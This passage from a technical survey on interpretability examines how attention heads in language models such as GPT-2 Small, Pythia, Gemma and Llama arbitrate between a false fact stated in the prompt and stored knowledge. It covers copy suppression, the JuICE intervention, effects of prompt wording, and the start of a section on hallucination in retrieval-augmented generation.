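A head can favour the memory answer by raising the score of "Paris" or lowering the score of "Rome". The capital-city experiments mostly ranked heads by their effect on the difference between the two scores, which doesn't distinguish these cases. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined the two scores separately in *Competition of Mechanisms* and found that the strongest memory heads in GPT-2 Small work by lowering the context answer's score. Later studies asked whether these heads lower it because the answer is false or because it is a copy.

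### The "Redefine" prompt

A typical prompt in this experiment is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The context answer is "Google", the memory answer is "Apple", and the final "by" is the answer position. Up to that point, the second sentence exactly repeats the wording of the first, so an induction head can copy "Google" by its strict rule.

The false statements come from CounterFact, and both answers are single tokens. Ortu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 heads, and Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads. They report keeping only sentences that the model completed correctly without the false statement. However, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues checked the published data in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found that this held for 9,137 of the Pythia prompts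 but only 5,179 of the GPT-2 prompts, so in nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts the false statement may not have contradicted anything the model had stored.

GPT-2 favoured the memory answer on about 4 percent of the prompts and Pythia on 30 percent. Memory answers were more common when the two candidate words were similar in meaning, and in Pythia they reached almost 45 percent for the most similar pairs.

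### Both answers, layer by layer

To follow the two answers through the model, Ortu and colleagues scored the residual stream after every layer as if it were the last:

$$s_i^l(y) = u_y \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x_i^l).$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. This method, called the logit lens, can be misleading in early layers.

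In GPT-2's early layers, the memory answer scored highest at the subject, "iPhone". The first feed-forward layer raised its score at the subject in the second sentence from 0.9 to 1.93 on average. The context answer scored highest at the false word. Later in the model, both scores rose at the answer position from below 1 to around 15, and the context answer scored higher than the memory answer after the fifth layer.

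The result for the subject position depends on the choice of prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the prompts used for GPT-2 were mostly about vehicles and electronics, and many of the product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the answer. On prompts about arts and entertainment, neither answer scored highly at the subject. In Pythia, the memory answer was strongest at the relation words ("was developed by") in the first sentence.

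Ortu and colleagues then measured what each attention block and feed-forward layer adds at the answer position. With $a_c$ for the context answer and $a_m$ for the memory answer, their measure is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{DLA}(a_c) - \mathrm{DLA}(a_m),$$

so a positive value favours copying. In GPT-2, both kinds of component contributed almost nothing in the first five layers. After that, attention blocks usually contributed more than feed-forward layers did. In Dotsinski and colleagues' reproduction, attention peaked at about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9, and the feed-forward layers reached about 0.7. The last attention block went the other way, with a $\Delta$ of about −0.8.

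### Attending to "Google" and lowering its score

Ortu and colleagues next computed $\Delta$ for each head. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) were among those that strongly favoured the context answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the memory answer. Head 10.7 supplied 33 percent of the network's total negative contribution, and head 11.10 supplied 37 percent. Head 11.10 is in the last layer, which helps to explain why that layer's attention block favoured the memory answer.

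All of these heads attended mainly to the false answer in the context. Copying heads must attend to it, but heads that favour the memory answer could have attended to "iPhone" instead. When the two answers were scored separately, heads 10.7 and 11.10 contributed −1.13 and −1.05 to the context answer, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Both contributed less than their layer's average to the memory answer, so they weren't supplying "Apple".

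Like the toy head, these heads in a real model suppress the copied answer. Head 10.7 attends to the same word as head 9.9 but has the opposite effect on the answer. This pattern is not universal. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that memory heads attended less than context heads to an image that contradicted common sense.

Removing both heads lowered the share of memory answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. At their normal strength, the heads changed the outcome on only about one prompt in thirty, even though they supplied 70 percent of the negative contribution. A model can therefore follow the context almost every time even when these heads are strongly active.

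### Rescaling the attention weight

To strengthen the two heads, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the answer position to the false answer by a factor $\lambda$. They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. If $c$ is the position of the false answer, the new head output is

$$o_N' = o_N + (\lambda - 1)\,\alpha_{N,c}\, f(x_c).$$

If $f(x_c)$ lowers the score of "Google", a factor of 5 makes the head's contribution through that token five times as negative. Ortu and colleagues tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best. The share of memory answers rose from 4 to 50 percent in GPT-2 and from 30 to 50 percent in Pythia, where they changed three heads (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8). Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment after filtering the prompts properly, and the share rose from 4.98 to 46.15 percent, so the main result doesn't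 depend on the faulty sample.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, added a control in which they boosted random heads from the same layers of GPT-2. At factors up to 10, the model still mostly gave the context answer. They also tested different combinations of three sentence forms: the plain form, "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". The table gives the percentage of memory answers for some of these combinations.

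| False statement | Sentence to complete | No change | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain | "Consider" | 6.0 | 61.8 | 39.2 |
| "Consider" | Plain | 21.9 | 76.5 | 54.3 |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1 | 29.9 | 33.0 |

Boosting the heads helped in every case. In the baseline, changing only the form of the false statement raised memory answers from 4.1 to 21.9 percent, which shows how much the wording contributes to copying. With a factor of 100, the model almost never gave the memory answer in any combination.

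This experiment can't show that the heads recognise a false statement, because the researchers themselves boosted the heads' attention to the false answer. Any head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would give the same result.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues had already described head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, and they name 11.10 as a second head of the same type. They studied 10.7 on ordinary web text, where most sentences involve no knowledge conflict. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

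They tested both parts of this account using the head's weights. First, they fed in each vocabulary token as the only source, to see what the head adds when it attends to that token. For 84.7 percent of the roughly 50,000 tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". Second, they gave the head a query made from one token's output vector $u_y$, as if the model were about to predict that token. The best-matching key belonged to the same token in 95.7 percent of cases.

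The second result explains why a suppressing head attends to the context answer. By layer 10, copying heads have added something close to $u_{\text{Google}}$ to the residual stream at the answer position. The query of head 10.7 then matches "Google" in the prompt, so the head attends to it. On this account, the attention weight is high because the model is about to copy the word. This explanation is incomplete, though, because McDougall and colleagues found that real queries also depend on information outside the direction of $u_y$.

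In a separate task, the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the heads that Ortu and colleagues found copying the false answer, contribute most to drawing 10.7's attention to the name they copy. Ablating such copying heads leaves 10.7 with less to suppress, so its contribution shrinks too. The two suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in that task. Head 11.10 is in a later layer and can suppress a copy that 10.7 does not, so removing both at once, as Ortu and colleagues did, is a better test than removing 10.7 alone.

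McDougall and colleagues also estimated how much of 10.7's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything the head does except lowering the scores of strongly predicted tokens that it attends to. They then compared the change in the model's output probabilities, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change from ablating the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769.$$

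By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of the head's effect across web text. The figure drops to 45 percent when the measure is absolute change in the model's loss. By either measure, much of what the head does is unrelated to facts. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain nothing true or false, head 10.7 suppressed the expected copy more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

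### Putting the true answer in the prompt

Ortu and colleagues cite this work and agree that their two heads suppress copying. This does not establish whether the heads also suppress copying when the copied answer is true. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false answer with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". They then boosted the same heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

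When the statement was true, multiplying a head's attention weight on "Apple" by larger factors made correct answers steadily less common. GPT-2's rate of correct answers fell below 90 percent at a factor of 5 and below 70 percent at a factor of 10. Pythia's rate also fell below 70 percent at a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". This suggests that the head attends to "Apple" and lowers its score even when the statement is true. If the attention weight were close to zero, multiplying it by 10 would have little effect, and if the head attended to "Apple" without lowering its score, the increase would do no harm.

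This is good evidence that the heads don't suppress only false copies, but they may still suppress false copies more strongly than true ones. In GPT-2, scaling by a factor of 5 switched about half of the answers away from a false copy but seems to have switched far fewer away from a true one. General copy suppression could still produce that difference, because the model's stored knowledge also supports "Apple", which gives the true copy a larger lead for the heads to overcome.

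Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead describe the GPT-2 heads as "copy regulators" that penalise false copies and reward true ones. If so, strengthening the heads should not make a true copy less likely, yet Campregher and colleagues found that it did. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights also supports general suppression, at least for head 10.7. Measuring each head's contribution to "Apple" at normal strength when the prompt states the truth would be the direct way to settle the disagreement. The three reproductions are not entirely independent, as Maria Heuss co-authored all three.

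### Where the memory answer comes from

If the heads only suppress "Google", "Apple" must come from somewhere else. Campregher and colleagues noticed that in 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the correct answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The model can copy "Microsoft" from there once the heads suppress the false answer. With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the memory answer on 71 percent of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the memory answer only 23 percent of the time and neither answer 45 percent of the time.

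Part of the rise from 4 to 50 percent therefore consists of one copied answer replacing another. Pythia depended less on such hints. Only 29 percent of its prompts contained one, and on the rest, boosting its heads still raised the share of memory answers from about 30 to 40 percent.

Dotsinski and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This change alone brought GPT-2's memory answers to 49.8 percent, about as many as boosting the heads had produced with the original prompt. Boosting the heads as well, which the paper calls an ablation, cut context answers from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329 but raised memory answers only from 2,158 to 2,751, so in most cases something other than the stored fact replaced the copied answer. The paper reports a memory rate of 94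 percent, which leaves out the roughly 1,400 prompts where the model gave neither answer. Counting those, the rate is 64 percent.

### Differences between topics and models

A head that suppresses both true and false copies may do so only for certain kinds of word. Campregher and colleagues divided the prompts by subject type and answer type, and found that in GPT-2 the answer type had much more influence on the heads' contributions. The main heads' contributions varied in strength but not in direction.

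Pythia's heads were more specialised. Head 20.18, one of the three that Ortu and colleagues boosted, contributed strongly when the answer was a location or a language and very little when it was an organisation. The words most prominent in its weights are also about places and languages. Head 24.5 favoured the context answer for locations and the memory answer for languages. These effects cancelled out, leaving an average $\Delta$ of only 0.03 over all prompts, so ranking heads by their average would miss it. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads specialise more in larger models, but comparing two models from different families isn't enough to establish this.

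Topic also affects the result of boosting. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by subject and found that, with boosting, the memory answer beat the context answer in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. In the first two, nearly every prompt asks which company made a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's.

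The same researchers looked for suppressing heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than the other two. They found one head that clearly favoured the context answer, while support for the memory answer was spread over many heads. Boosting the two strongest memory heads, or switching off the context head, raised the share of memory answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The effect may be spread across more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution may miss the important ones. Pruning many heads at once, as in the capital-city experiments, would partly address the first problem but not the second.

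### Prompts that separate recall from suppression

A negative $\Delta$ on the "Redefine" prompt can come from a head that recalls the fact, a head that suppresses only false copies, or a head that suppresses any copy. These heads should differ in what they add to each answer's score on other prompts. The product "Velmor" in the last row is invented, so the model has no stored answer for it.

| Prompt | Recalls the fact | Suppresses false copies | Suppresses any copy |
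|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by | Raises "Apple" | Lowers "Google" | Lowers "Google" |
| iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by | Raises "Apple" | Little effect | Lowers "Apple" |
| iPhone was developed by | Raises "Apple" | Little effect | Little effect |
| Velmor was developed by Google. Velmor was developed by | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers "Google" |

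The first prompt separates recall from suppression, as long as researchers report both scores and not just their difference. The second and fourth prompts separate the two kinds of suppression. In the third prompt, the subject must not contain the answer, because a head that suppresses any copied word could lower the score for "Microsoft" after "Microsoft Office 2007 was developed by".

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small fits the last column. It lowers the false answer on the first prompt, and it suppresses copies in random sequences, which are a more extreme version of the fourth prompt. Its behaviour on the second prompt is less certain, because Campregher and colleagues boosted it together with head 11.10 and measured only the model's answers. This problem is worse for Pythia, where they boosted three heads together, one of which, 20.18, hardly responds to organisations. One of the three could recall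 facts while the others suppress copies, and it would be impossible to tell from the combined result.

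## Heads that carry both answers at once

Whether a copy-suppressing head counts as a memory head depends on whether the prompt is true. Li, Chen and Tong found a similar dependence in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. When they presented the same false fact in two ways, some of the most influential heads supported opposite answers.

### The ParaConflict prompts

Li and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, checked them with GPT-4 and by hand, and built six sets of prompts that later work calls ParaConflict. The sets on capitals, official languages and company founders have about 200 facts each, and those on company headquarters, book authors and athletes' sports have about 500 each.

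Each fact appears in three prompts. The clean prompt is "The name of the capital city of France is". The short conflict prompt puts the false statement "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing" before the clean prompt. The coherent conflict prompt replaces that statement with a paragraph from a template that GPT-4o wrote. The paragraph names Beijing three times and calls it the heart of France. The prompt then gives a question and the start of an answer. As in the earlier experiments, the conflict label applies to the whole prompt.

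The six models have between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters and had no instruction training. On average they gave the correct answer to 73 percent of the clean prompts, 21 percent of the short conflicts and 0.4 percent of the coherent ones.

### One head, two kinds of text

Li and colleagues used Gemma, a model with about two billion parameters and 26 layers, and kept only the capitals that it completed correctly from the clean prompt. They zeroed one attention block, one feed-forward layer or one whole layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of the memory answer. Nearly every removal lowered that probability on clean prompts and raised it on coherent conflicts. On short conflicts, some removals raised it and others lowered it. Only seven removals raised it on all three versions, six of them of attention blocks and one of a feed-forward layer.

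The starting probabilities explain part of this pattern. On clean prompts "Paris" is the model's answer, so damage to the model is more likely to lower the probability of that answer than to raise it. On coherent conflicts the probability of the memory answer starts at 0.03, so it can fall very little further.

The results for single heads are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much zeroing them raised the probability of the context answer on short conflicts, then zeroed the top four on coherent conflicts too. The table gives the change in each answer's probability.

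| Prompt and answer | Without head 8.0 | Without head 15.6 | Without head 9.3 | Without head 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conflict, context answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Short conflict, memory answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Coherent conflict, context answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Coherent conflict, memory answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

On short conflicts, removing any of the four heads made the context answer more likely. The paper calls them context heads for this reason, but they act as memory heads here, since removing a head that favours an answer should make that answer less likely. On coherent conflicts, heads 8.0 and 15.6 kept this role, but 9.3 and 13.5 favoured the context answer instead. A ceiling on the context answer can't fully explain this change, because removing 8.0 or 15.6 made that answer even more likely on the same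 prompts.

Head 9.3 may have added something different to the residual stream. But later layers also respond to an ablation, so they may instead have used the same addition differently. Direct logit attribution on both kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

A head can produce such a reversal with fixed weights. For example, a head might turn "France" into (0, 2) and "Rome" into (2, 0), where the first number is a push towards "Rome" and the second a push towards "Paris". This head both recalls and copies. Suppose its attention scores are 2 for "France", 1 for each occurrence of "Rome" and 0 for one other token. If "Rome" occurs once, the head adds (0.49, 1.33) and favours "Paris" by 0.84. If "Rome" occurs four times, its total attention weight rises from 0.24 to 0.56, so the head adds (1.13, 0.77) and favours "Rome" by 0.36.

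Li and colleagues call this "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory". The toy head literally superposes the two, because it raises both answers' scores on both prompts. The Gemma figures are net effects, so they show that a head can switch between promoting the context's answer and promoting the stored one, but not that its output contains both at once.

### Why good interventions don't add up

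Pruning methods such as PH3 score heads separately and then remove many together. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) criticises testing heads in isolation because it ignores how they interact. To measure this problem, Li and colleagues used a small part of the capitals data to find the heads whose removal most raised the memory answer on coherent conflicts. They then removed growing numbers of these heads and tested Gemma on the remaining capitals.

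| Heads removed | Probability of the memory answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

The fall from 0.24 to 0.14 means that the additional removals did harm, whereas some flattening would be unremarkable because probabilities can't grow without limit. According to Li and colleagues, removing an early head changes the residual stream that later heads read, so a later head may no longer play the role it had when they scored it. The fall could also be partly due to general damage from removing ten heads, or to selection from a small sample, which may have let in heads whose benefit was partly luck.

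### Running the model twice

Their method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), tries to avoid both problems: heads that change roles between prompts and heads that change roles during the intervention. It begins by scoring every head on four examples, each in all three prompt versions. For a target answer $y$ and prompt version $t$, the score is

$$S_h^t = \sum_{x \in D_t} \sum_{\alpha} \Big[ P\big(y \mid x,\; o_h \leftarrow (1+\alpha)\, o_h\big) - P(y \mid x) \Big],$$

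where $D_t$ contains the example prompts of that version and $\alpha$ runs over several scaling factors. Each head gets one set of scores for positive factors, which amplify its output, and another for negative factors, which shrink or reverse it. The method discards any head with a negative score on any version. It adds up the remaining heads' scores over the three versions and keeps the best 5 for each direction of scaling, or 10 in the larger models.

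The model then processes the prompt twice. The first run is unmodified, and the method saves the selected heads' outputs $o_h^{(1)}$. In the second run, each selected head computes a new output $o_h^{(2)}$, and the method adds a multiple of the saved one:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h^{(2)} + \beta\, o_h^{(1)}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads that help when amplified and negative for those that help when reduced. Li and colleagues chose its values using validation data.

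A single-run version, JuNE (Just Run Once), scales $o_h^{(2)}$ itself. Changes to earlier heads may already have altered a later head's output, so JuNE may scale something other than what the selection step measured. JuICE instead adds or subtracts the output from the undisturbed run, which is closer to what that step measured.

JuICE doesn't separate the two signals inside a head. If it subtracts the toy head's output of (1.13, 0.77), both answers lose support, and "Paris" gains on "Rome" only because "Rome" loses more. Much of JuICE's success depends on its selection step, which excludes heads like 9.3 whose net effect switches from one answer to the other. JuICE's success therefore shows that some heads keep a consistent net effect across all three versions.

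### Results against pruning and decoding

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the six kinds of fact when the aim was to restore the memory answer. In each pair, the first number is for short conflicts and the second is for coherent conflicts. The pruning column shows results for PH3, which used its usual 200 examples to find heads, while JuNE and JuICE used four.

| Model | Clean prompt, no change | Conflicts, no change | Pruning | One run (JuNE) | Two runs (JuICE) |
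|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.1 | 11.3 / 0.2 | 41.1 / 42.4 | 59.4 / 52.7 | 75.3 / 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5 | 25.9 / 0.2 | 82.0 / 54.5 | 74.4 / 71.1 | 82.5 / 83.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.7 | 11.0 / 0.4 | 78.1 / 39.2 | 77.4 / 73.7 | 84.2 / 84.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0 | 29.0 / 1.8 | 78.4 / 62.3 | 73.0 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 31.8 / 0.0 | 34.3 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 43.7 | 53.4 / 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 | 59.8 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 43.2 | 67.8 / 51.6 | 71.8 / 63.5 |

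On short conflicts, JuICE has almost no advantage over pruning in LLaMA2-7B and does slightly worse in OLMo-7B. Its advantage is much larger on coherent conflicts, where the average over the six models rises from 40 percent with pruning to 59 percent with JuNE and 70 percent with JuICE. More of the gain over pruning therefore comes from how Li and colleagues choose and scale heads than from the second run. In Gemma, however, about two-thirds of the gain comes from the second run.

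Models can score higher with these interventions than on the clean prompt. StableLM 2 named the right author for only 6.3 percent of books on the clean prompt, but for 76.6 percent with JuICE on short conflicts and for 70.5 percent with pruning. The model must have stored most of these authors, and the clean prompt probably led it to begin its answer some other way. Some of the improvement elsewhere may also come from the form of the answer, as in the experiment with one head in Pythia.

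Li and colleagues selected all the heads using data on capitals. In Gemma, intervening on these heads raised accuracy on athletes' sports from 18.1 to 95.4 percent for short conflicts, so their effect extends beyond geographical names. Rewording the prompts reduced the benefit. With JuICE, LLaMA3-8B averaged about 71 percent on paraphrased conflicts instead of 84, but without any intervention it averaged less than 2 percent.

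Li and colleagues also tested the opposite aim, making the model follow the context, on NQ-Swap, which uses Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, and on four tasks from MemoTrap. In one MemoTrap task, the model must end "Better late than" with "early". They added a decoding baseline, CAD (context-aware decoding), which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the context and leaves the heads unchanged. LLaMA3-8B averaged 43.4 percent over the five tasks with no intervention, 51.2 with CAD, 55.6 with pruning and 66.8 with JuICE.

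Part of this lead comes from the proverb-ending task, which also supplied the examples for selecting heads. On NQ-Swap, the task of the five most like answering from a retrieved document, CAD beat JuICE in three of the six models, scoring 37.0 percent to JuICE's 13.0 percent in StableLM 2. JuICE also requires an extra run and stored activations. Li and colleagues note that they tested answers from memory only against entirely misleading contexts, whereas real contexts are often partly relevant.

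### A two-layer model with one shared head

Li and colleagues also built a small mathematical model in which a single head performs both tasks. It has two layers, each with one attention head, and no feed-forward layers. The vectors for tokens and positions are random and nearly orthogonal, so they hardly interfere with one another.

The model learns two tasks, and every sequence in both ends with the same query token $q$. In factual recall, a subject such as "France" appears among noise tokens, and the model should predict the subject's stored answer after the final $q$. In induction, $q$ also appears earlier in the sequence, and the model should predict the token that followed it there. A knowledge conflict is a sequence that contains both a subject and an earlier $q$.

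The first head passes each token's identity to the next token. The second head attends to the token after the earlier $q$, with strength $C_1$, and to the subject, with strength $C_2$. It copies the former with strength $C_3$ and turns the latter into its stored answer with strength $C_4$. For a sequence of length $T$, the scores are approximately

$$\text{context answer: } \frac{C_3 e^{C_1}}{Z}, \qquad \text{memory answer: } \frac{C_4 e^{C_2}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2.$$

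The model gives the memory answer when $C_4 e^{C_2}$ exceeds $C_3 e^{C_1}$. Neither training task contains a contradiction by itself, and the conflict arises only when one prompt triggers both.

Li and colleagues prove that this construction solves both tasks perfectly and that gradient descent can find the second head's weights when they start at zero. The training proof needs stronger assumptions: a first layer that already works, no position vectors, attention without softmax, exactly orthogonal token vectors and no repeated examples. The training result also holds only in expectation.

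They then prove that two runs can succeed where one fails. Let $C_1 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = C_4 = 1$ and $T = 10$. Zeroing both heads in one run leaves no score for either answer, so the model guesses. JuICE uses two runs, here with $\beta = -1$. In the first, the context answer scores 0.78 and the memory answer 0.11. The second run cancels the first head, so the second head can no longer find the token after $q$. It attends mainly to the subject, and the scores become 0.06 for the context answer and 0.45 for the memory answer. Subtracting the output saved from the first run gives −0.72 and 0.35, so the model gives the memory answer.

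The theorem shows how a head can change roles once an earlier head is gone, but not that a large model must have shared heads. The small model has only one head that can do either task, while a model with hundreds of heads could learn to separate the tasks. The comparison with pruning is also extreme, since it removes every head in the model.

### Leaving out heads that support both answers

If shared heads make interventions less effective, leaving them out should help. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested this on intra-memory conflicts, where both competing answers are in the weights and the prompt states neither. They continued training four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. They also ran a test on DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts with altered versions.

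For each prompt, Pham and colleagues listed the 30 heads that contributed most to the score of each stored answer. They tried to switch the model to the answer it had not given, either by zeroing the heads behind its current answer or by amplifying the heads behind the other one, using a version of JuICE with a factor of 5. They then repeated this without the heads on both lists. On average, only 5 to 14 of the 30 heads remained, so more than half had contributed strongly to both answers. The table gives the percentage of answers switched before and after this filtering.

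| Model | Zeroing, invented people | Zeroing, real facts | Amplifying, invented people | Amplifying, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 → 66.9 | 43.4 → 41.0 | 96.0 → 98.3 | 77.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 → 84.0 | 46.2 → 40.9 | 91.5 → 98.8 | 57.3 → 73.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 → 99.4 | 51.6 → 51.1 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 68.4 → 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 → 81.7 | 33.1 → 20.3 | 83.9 → 97.0 | 48.3 → 55.5 |

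For invented people, zeroing only the heads left after filtering switched about twice as many answers in three of the models. This fits the idea that zeroing a shared head also removes support for the desired answer. However, some of the gain may come simply from zeroing fewer heads, and a control that dropped the same number at random would show how much. On real facts, filtering made zeroing less effective, slightly in some models and clearly in others, while amplification improved in three models and stayed level in GPT-2 XL. Pham and colleagues also patched in head outputs from a model trained without the contradictions. On real facts, filtering made this patching less successful in all four models, so the shared heads carry something useful for it.

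A head on both lists doesn't necessarily store both facts. After "University of", a head that raises the scores of all university names would contribute to both candidates. The geographical memory head in Pythia may work similarly. A general increase in the scores of answers of the right type can't determine which of two such answers the model gives.

Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that matter across many facts. Patching the heads that ranked highly on at least half of the prompts switched 5 to 52 percent of answers about invented people and 3 to 29 percent about real facts. Both ranges are well below the results for heads chosen separately for each prompt. They treat this as evidence against an easily found common circuit, not as proof that none exists. Ortu and colleagues report a small, identifiable set of upper-layer heads that resolve conflicts in models that process both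 images and text. In those conflicts, an image contradicts common sense, so both findings may be right.

### Wording, repetition and other influences on the choice

The short and coherent conflicts in ParaConflict differ in length, how often the false answer appears and how the question is worded. Any of these differences could have caused head 9.3 to switch from promoting one answer to promoting the other. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller varied such factors separately. They tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters from four families, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, which are newer than most models used in experiments on heads. They measured the models' answers but did not intervene on heads.

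| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | More memory answers overall (rank correlation 0.53) |
| More common country name | Clearly more memory answers in 17 of 31 models, no effect in Qwen3-32B |
| Training after the base model | Memory answers down 12.7 points in Qwen3, up 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct, down 5.0 in Ministral-3 Reasoning |
| Different wording of the question | Memory answers change by up to 95 points |
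| Coherent passage instead of a short statement | Context answers up in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points (median 19) |
| 128 tokens of unrelated prose after the false statement | Context answers up 64 points in Pythia-2.8B, down 39 in Ministral-3 Base 3B |
| False statement given twice | 85 to 97 percent context answers at every Pythia size |
| "Is not" instead of "is" in the statement | Context answers down from 51 to 9 percent in Pythia-12B, almost unchanged in Pythia-160M |

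Some of the effect of model size comes from what the models have stored. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no book authors even without a conflict, so they had no answer from memory to give. The figures on post-training also need care, because Fouilhé and colleagues prompted every model in plain text, without its chat format, and allowed the reasoning models only ten tokens.

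The effect of repetition suggests that the coherent conflicts may work partly because they name Beijing several times. Coherence isn't always necessary, since a paragraph about plant cells had a similar effect in the larger Pythia models. When that paragraph came before the false statement instead of after it, the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B fell from 92.5 to 40.7 percent. If the model simply preferred to copy the most recent statement, the share would have risen.

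The prompt's wording had the largest effect. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer when the prompt ended with a question and "A:", but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country.

### What the label "memory head" can describe

A head's weights don't change between prompts, so some description of the head must hold for every prompt. That description has to cover which tokens the head attends to and what it adds when it does. Copy suppression is such a description for head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, whereas "memory head" only describes the head's effect on prompts that state something false.

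A head's label can still carry over to new prompts. Heads 8.0 and 15.6 in Gemma kept their roles when a paragraph replaced the short statement, and the heads that JuICE selected using data on capitals also worked for sports and authors. The labels for heads 9.3 and 13.5 stopped holding after the first change of text.

To call a head a memory head is therefore to describe its net effect on a specified set of prompts, and whether the label holds on other prompts has to be tested for each head. Short conflicts and coherent conflicts are both fairly mild tests, because unmodified models mostly give the context answer in each case. A harder test would use the two wordings that reverse Qwen3-14B's answers and measure how much each head contributes to both candidate answers under each wording.

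## Head activity when the context is a retrieved passage

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put a false statement in the prompt, and the model only had to produce a word or two. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by contrast, a search component picks passages from a collection, and the model writes a response based on them, often several sentences long. The passages are usually accurate, and the response can go wrong in ways unrelated to a stored answer.

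Three studies have examined attention heads in conditions closer to retrieval. Only some of their experiments concern knowledge conflict, because the others did not check what the model had stored.

### Unsupported output is not always a knowledge conflict

An annotator can compare a response with the passage and mark the claims that the passage doesn't support. But a knowledge conflict also depends on the model's stored answer, which the annotator can't determine from the two texts. The table gives four cases for a question about when a museum opened.

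| Passage | Stored answer | Response | Does the passage support it? | Knowledge conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened in 1998" | 1989 | 1989 | No | Yes |
| "Opened in 1998" | None | 1989 | No | No |
| Gives no date | 1989 | 1989 | No | No |
| "Opened in 1998" | 1989 | 1998 | Yes | Yes |

An annotator would mark the first two responses the same way, because the passages and the responses are identical. Researchers have to ask the model the question without the passage to tell these cases apart. When the passage gives no date, the model may be adding a correct fact from memory that contradicts nothing. The last case does involve a conflict, but the annotator has nothing to mark because the model followed the passage.

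### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to detect RAG hallucinations, their term for responses that contradict or go beyond a retrieved passage even though the passage is accurate and relevant. They note that a conflict between the passage and the model's memory can lead to a hallucination but doesn't always, and they treat the two as separate problems.

The analysis used Llama2-7B-chat and the training set of RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which human annotators marked hallucinations. The responses answer questions, summarise news or turn structured data into text. For each response, the researchers computed one score from the attention heads and another from the feed-forward layers.

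The external context score is meant to measure how far the model uses the passage. For one head at one token $n$ of the response, it takes the 10 percent of passage tokens with the highest attention weights, a set called $I$ here. It then averages the vectors of those tokens after the last layer, $L$, and compares the average with the vector at token $n$:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^{L},\;\; x_n^{L}\right).$$

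The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

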